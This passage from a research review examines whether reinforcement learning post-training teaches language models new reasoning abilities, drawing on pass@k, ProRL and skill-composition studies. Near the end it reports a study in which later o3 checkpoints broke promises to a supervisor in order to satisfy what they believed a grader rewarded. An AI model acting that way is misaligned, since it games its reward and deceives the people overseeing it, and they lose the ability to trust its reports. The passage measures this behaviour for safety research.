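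| 2 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 20 | 98% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 30 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | practically zero | 100 | 90% |

A base model making a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 2,000 of solving the ten-choice problem. But selecting the right choices takes only 100 bits, less than half of what the 13-parameter adapter can store.

GRPO could not learn the chain from the ten-choice problem alone, because no rollout would earn a reward. But if the training set also has ten easier problems that each need one of the choices, the model should succeed on each about once in 1,000 rollouts. It would then take roughly 10,000 rollouts, instead of 10³⁰, for every choice to be rewarded. This assumes that the same choices work on the easy and hard problems. If the right choice depends on the problem, the update has to encode a rule for choosing,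 which may take more bits.

If training combines a chain of choices into a solution, some people would call this elicitation because the base model could already make each choice, while others would call it teaching because the base model would practically never have produced the whole solution. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions and partly about whether real training runs build such chains.

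### Base models that catch up at large k

The best-known evidence for elicitation comes from Yue and colleagues, who compared published reinforcement learning models with their base models. In mathematics, the models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on tests such as MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

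On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, another base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 problems from a competition collection called Omni-MATH, and kept another 821 for testing.

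| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Even on the training problems, coverage fell while pass@1 quadrupled. Group size helps explain why the model didn't learn to solve the remaining third. Each group had eight rollouts, so a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts would have a correct rollout in only about 3% of groups.

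Coverage falls in fewer cases than the published curves suggest. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% to 97.4%) than the base model (96.2%). On the Omni-MATH test problems, three of the six matched or exceeded the base model. Coverage seems to change little at first and then fall with further training.

The coverage test can detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues applied it to a 7B Qwen model trained by SFT on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the trained model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k.

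### How much lucky guessing matters

Lucky guesses become more likely as k grows, and they could favor base models, whose answers usually vary more. To reduce the problem, Yue and colleagues had the 7B base model answer the AIME 2024 questions without reasoning and removed those it got right only occasionally, which left 18 of the 30. The base model still caught up on these 18, but the removal of 12 shows that lucky guesses are a reasonable concern.

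They checked the trained model's rare successes on GSM8K in the same way as the base model's and found at least one sound solution to 23 of 25 problems, one fewer than for the base model. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of unit tests. Guessing makes the exact AIME figures unreliable, but it doesn't explain why base models catch up.

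### ProRL and longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Nvidia's ProRL (2025) tested this with a much longer run on varied tasks, starting from a model that could already reason. ProRL used a KL penalty and regularly replaced the reference copy to keep the model exploring. It argued that base models match the trained ones mainly where their earlier training was strong, and that reinforcement learning can greatly extend reasoning elsewhere.

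Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) re-tested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*. This team is separate from the others led by a Wu, and four of its eight members had worked on ProRL. They compared each trained model with its base model question by question, which reveals gains and losses that cancel out in an average. They allowed the models discussed below between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test.

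| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained model solves | Only base model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

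Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover is chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may solve it in one set of attempts and fail in the next. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain the Phi-4 result but not that of ProRL version 2, which lost more than three questions for each one it gained. ProRL ended with less coverage than its base, even though it had changed more than 60% of the stored weights.

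Most of version 2's gains (39 of 48) were outside mathematics, which partly supports its developers' argument. Version 1 also kept its lead over the base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts, but its lead disappeared on others. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems in one attempt and the base model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved them all. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%.

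Tests with this many attempts need an extremely accurate checker. If a checker accepts one wrong response in 1,000, a model that cannot solve a question still has a 64% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare checker errors can affect their counts.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem collection with SFT and with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model. Given 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%, so SFT increased the share of problems the model could solve in that many attempts, while DAPO reduced it.

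### Skills that a model combines only after training

Existing benchmarks may be poor tests of whether training teaches new abilities, because the base model has often seen similar problems. So Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first wrote solutions with the definitions in its prompts. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each function did.

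In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. The researchers trained it on single functions or on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and tested it on functions left out of this stage.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
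| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had combined them perfectly, it would have solved about 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the three-function problems, but it solved almost none. It lacked a way to combine the functions, and reinforcement learning on pairs taught it to do this well enough to work on longer chains.

On five-function problems, the pass@k results were the reverse of those in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, which the starting model could often solve given enough tries, the lead shrank with more attempts, as usual. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because their problems did little to reward learning any.

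The rewards needed to learn this still contain little information. One pass through the 50,000 training problems, with 16 rollouts each, would supply at most 800,000 bits, or 100 kilobytes.

It is less certain that the original Llama model couldn't combine functions. The first stage contained only single functions, so it may have taught the model to apply one function and stop. If so, reinforcement learning could have restored an ability the original model already had. More than half of the errors on three-function problems by the model that reinforcement learning started from came from ignoring the nesting. Testing the original model on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would help settle this.

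The training also helped with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of the game solved 17% of three-number problems before reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions and 35% after. A model that had the same string training but had not learned the basics failed completely. The training evidently taught or revived a general habit of combining steps, which helps only if the model has already learned the steps.

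### Building procedures from known ingredients

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model themselves, so they knew everything it had seen. They could also check every step it wrote. For these reasons, their study is the strongest 2026 evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities.

The task is to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining contained only such single-rule steps, in random sequences. During reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward if its output had the right form and ended in the target letter, whether or not the steps followed the rules.

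Responses could have at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The model could solve them only by taking shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but the trained model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts.

Training first made the single-rule steps more reliable. Valid shortcuts became common later and overtook the single-rule steps after about 12,500 iterations. By the end, most of the shortcuts the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. SFT on the model's own successful responses improved faster at first, but leveled off and produced many invalid shortcuts.

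Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this difference with the GRPO formula. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k₊ successful rollouts and k₋ failed ones. Adding up the advantages of the rollouts with that feature gives a total proportional to

k₊/n − k₋/(G − n),

which is the feature's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures. Suppose three of eight rollouts succeed. A valid shortcut that appears in two successes and one failure gets 2/3 − 1/5 ≈ +0.47, so GRPO reinforces it. An invalid one that appears in one success and four failures gets 1/3 − 4/5 ≈ −0.47, so GRPO discourages it. SFT on the successful rollouts would reinforce both.

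The base model's lack of any successes at the hardest levels is weaker evidence of a new ability than it looks. With 95% confidence, its average success rate was below about 1 in 11,000. At a rate just under that limit, training could have selected correct answers the base model already produced, using about 13 bits. The record of the steps is better evidence, because it shows the model developing procedures that were absent from its pretraining examples. However, the problems were difficult because of the token limit. With more tokens, the base model might have reached the same answers one rule at a time, in which case training taught it a shorter method.

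The result also depended on the base model having some experience of chaining reductions in pretraining, not just of individual reductions. In one control, the pretraining data contained as many reductions as in a successful run, but one reduction followed another less often. The model then learned far fewer shortcuts during reinforcement learning.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, using unfamiliar symbols for the gates. After SFT, the model rarely solved circuits that needed more steps than would fit, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a shortcut that neither stage had demonstrated or required, replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", on seven of nine circuits. This ability is less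 clearly new, because Qwen has probably seen the rules of logic in pretraining.

### Why the composition studies disagree

In other experiments from 2026, reinforcement learning extended combinations only after SFT had introduced them. The task in *Select and Improve* was to chain calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. If the SFT data included two-part chains, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved the model on longer chains. If the data included only the separate calculations, the same training brought no improvement. *Select and Improve* describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

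In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) had models with 4 to 32 billion parameters write programs that combine basic operations. They concluded that SFT creates the ability to combine them, while reinforcement learning maintains it without adding depth. A few SFT examples with no shortcut solution were enough to create the ability, but ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. This is the strongest 2026 evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't teach new abilities, partly because it includes a 32B model.

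The results may differ because training began with tasks of different difficulty. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs of functions, which their starting model could often solve given enough attempts. *Select and Improve* began with chains of at least three parts. If a model that has never practiced combining parts almost always fails on these chains, its groups of rollouts give no gradient, as in the ten-choice example. Training the same model on two-part chains and then on longer ones, without any SFT on chains, would test this explanation.

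Whether models learn new abilities also depends on what the training problems require. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed two together. Accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation with results from Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. They improved little on combined tasks after training on separate skills, but training on combined tasks taught them both the skills and how they interact.

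Transfer can be uneven even when it succeeds. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tracked the structure of solutions to Countdown. Trained models generalized to more numbers and to structures absent from their training, but remained weak on some structures of the same depth.

### Larger runs and agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from small models and training runs far shorter than those of leading companies. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might gain new abilities if they could act over many steps and learn from the results, as agents do. The coverage test is hard to apply to such tasks because a thousand attempts at a long task take far more computation than a thousand attempts at a math problem.

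In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a large run without safety training. They measured whether the model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% after learning that it rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

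The difference therefore grew from 16 to 78 points. A later checkpoint might simply respond more to any document, so Højmark and colleagues also used coding-style choices to compare sources of preference other than the grader. The differences between those sources changed comparatively little during the run. On average over 14 coding evaluations, including agent tasks, only the tendency to follow the grader's preferences clearly increased.

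This shows that a large run can change what guides a model's behavior, as well as make its answers more accurate. It doesn't show that the run taught new reasoning, because the measure is about whose preferences the model follows, and both checkpoints had already had some reinforcement learning. Both also reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of their responses to tests designed to reveal this behavior, so later training may have strengthened an existing tendency.

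A frontier model's performance can't tell us how much reinforcement learning contributed, because developers also change the pretraining data, add mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, and let the model write longer responses or use tools. Any of these can raise the final score or change how much reinforcement learning can add. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Reinforcement learning produced the rise to 55%, but that rise was possible only because of the checkpoint's earlier training.

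To measure what reinforcement learning contributed to a frontier model, researchers would need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning began. They would have to give that checkpoint and the final model the same tools and response limits, and test each with many attempts at problems written after both were trained.
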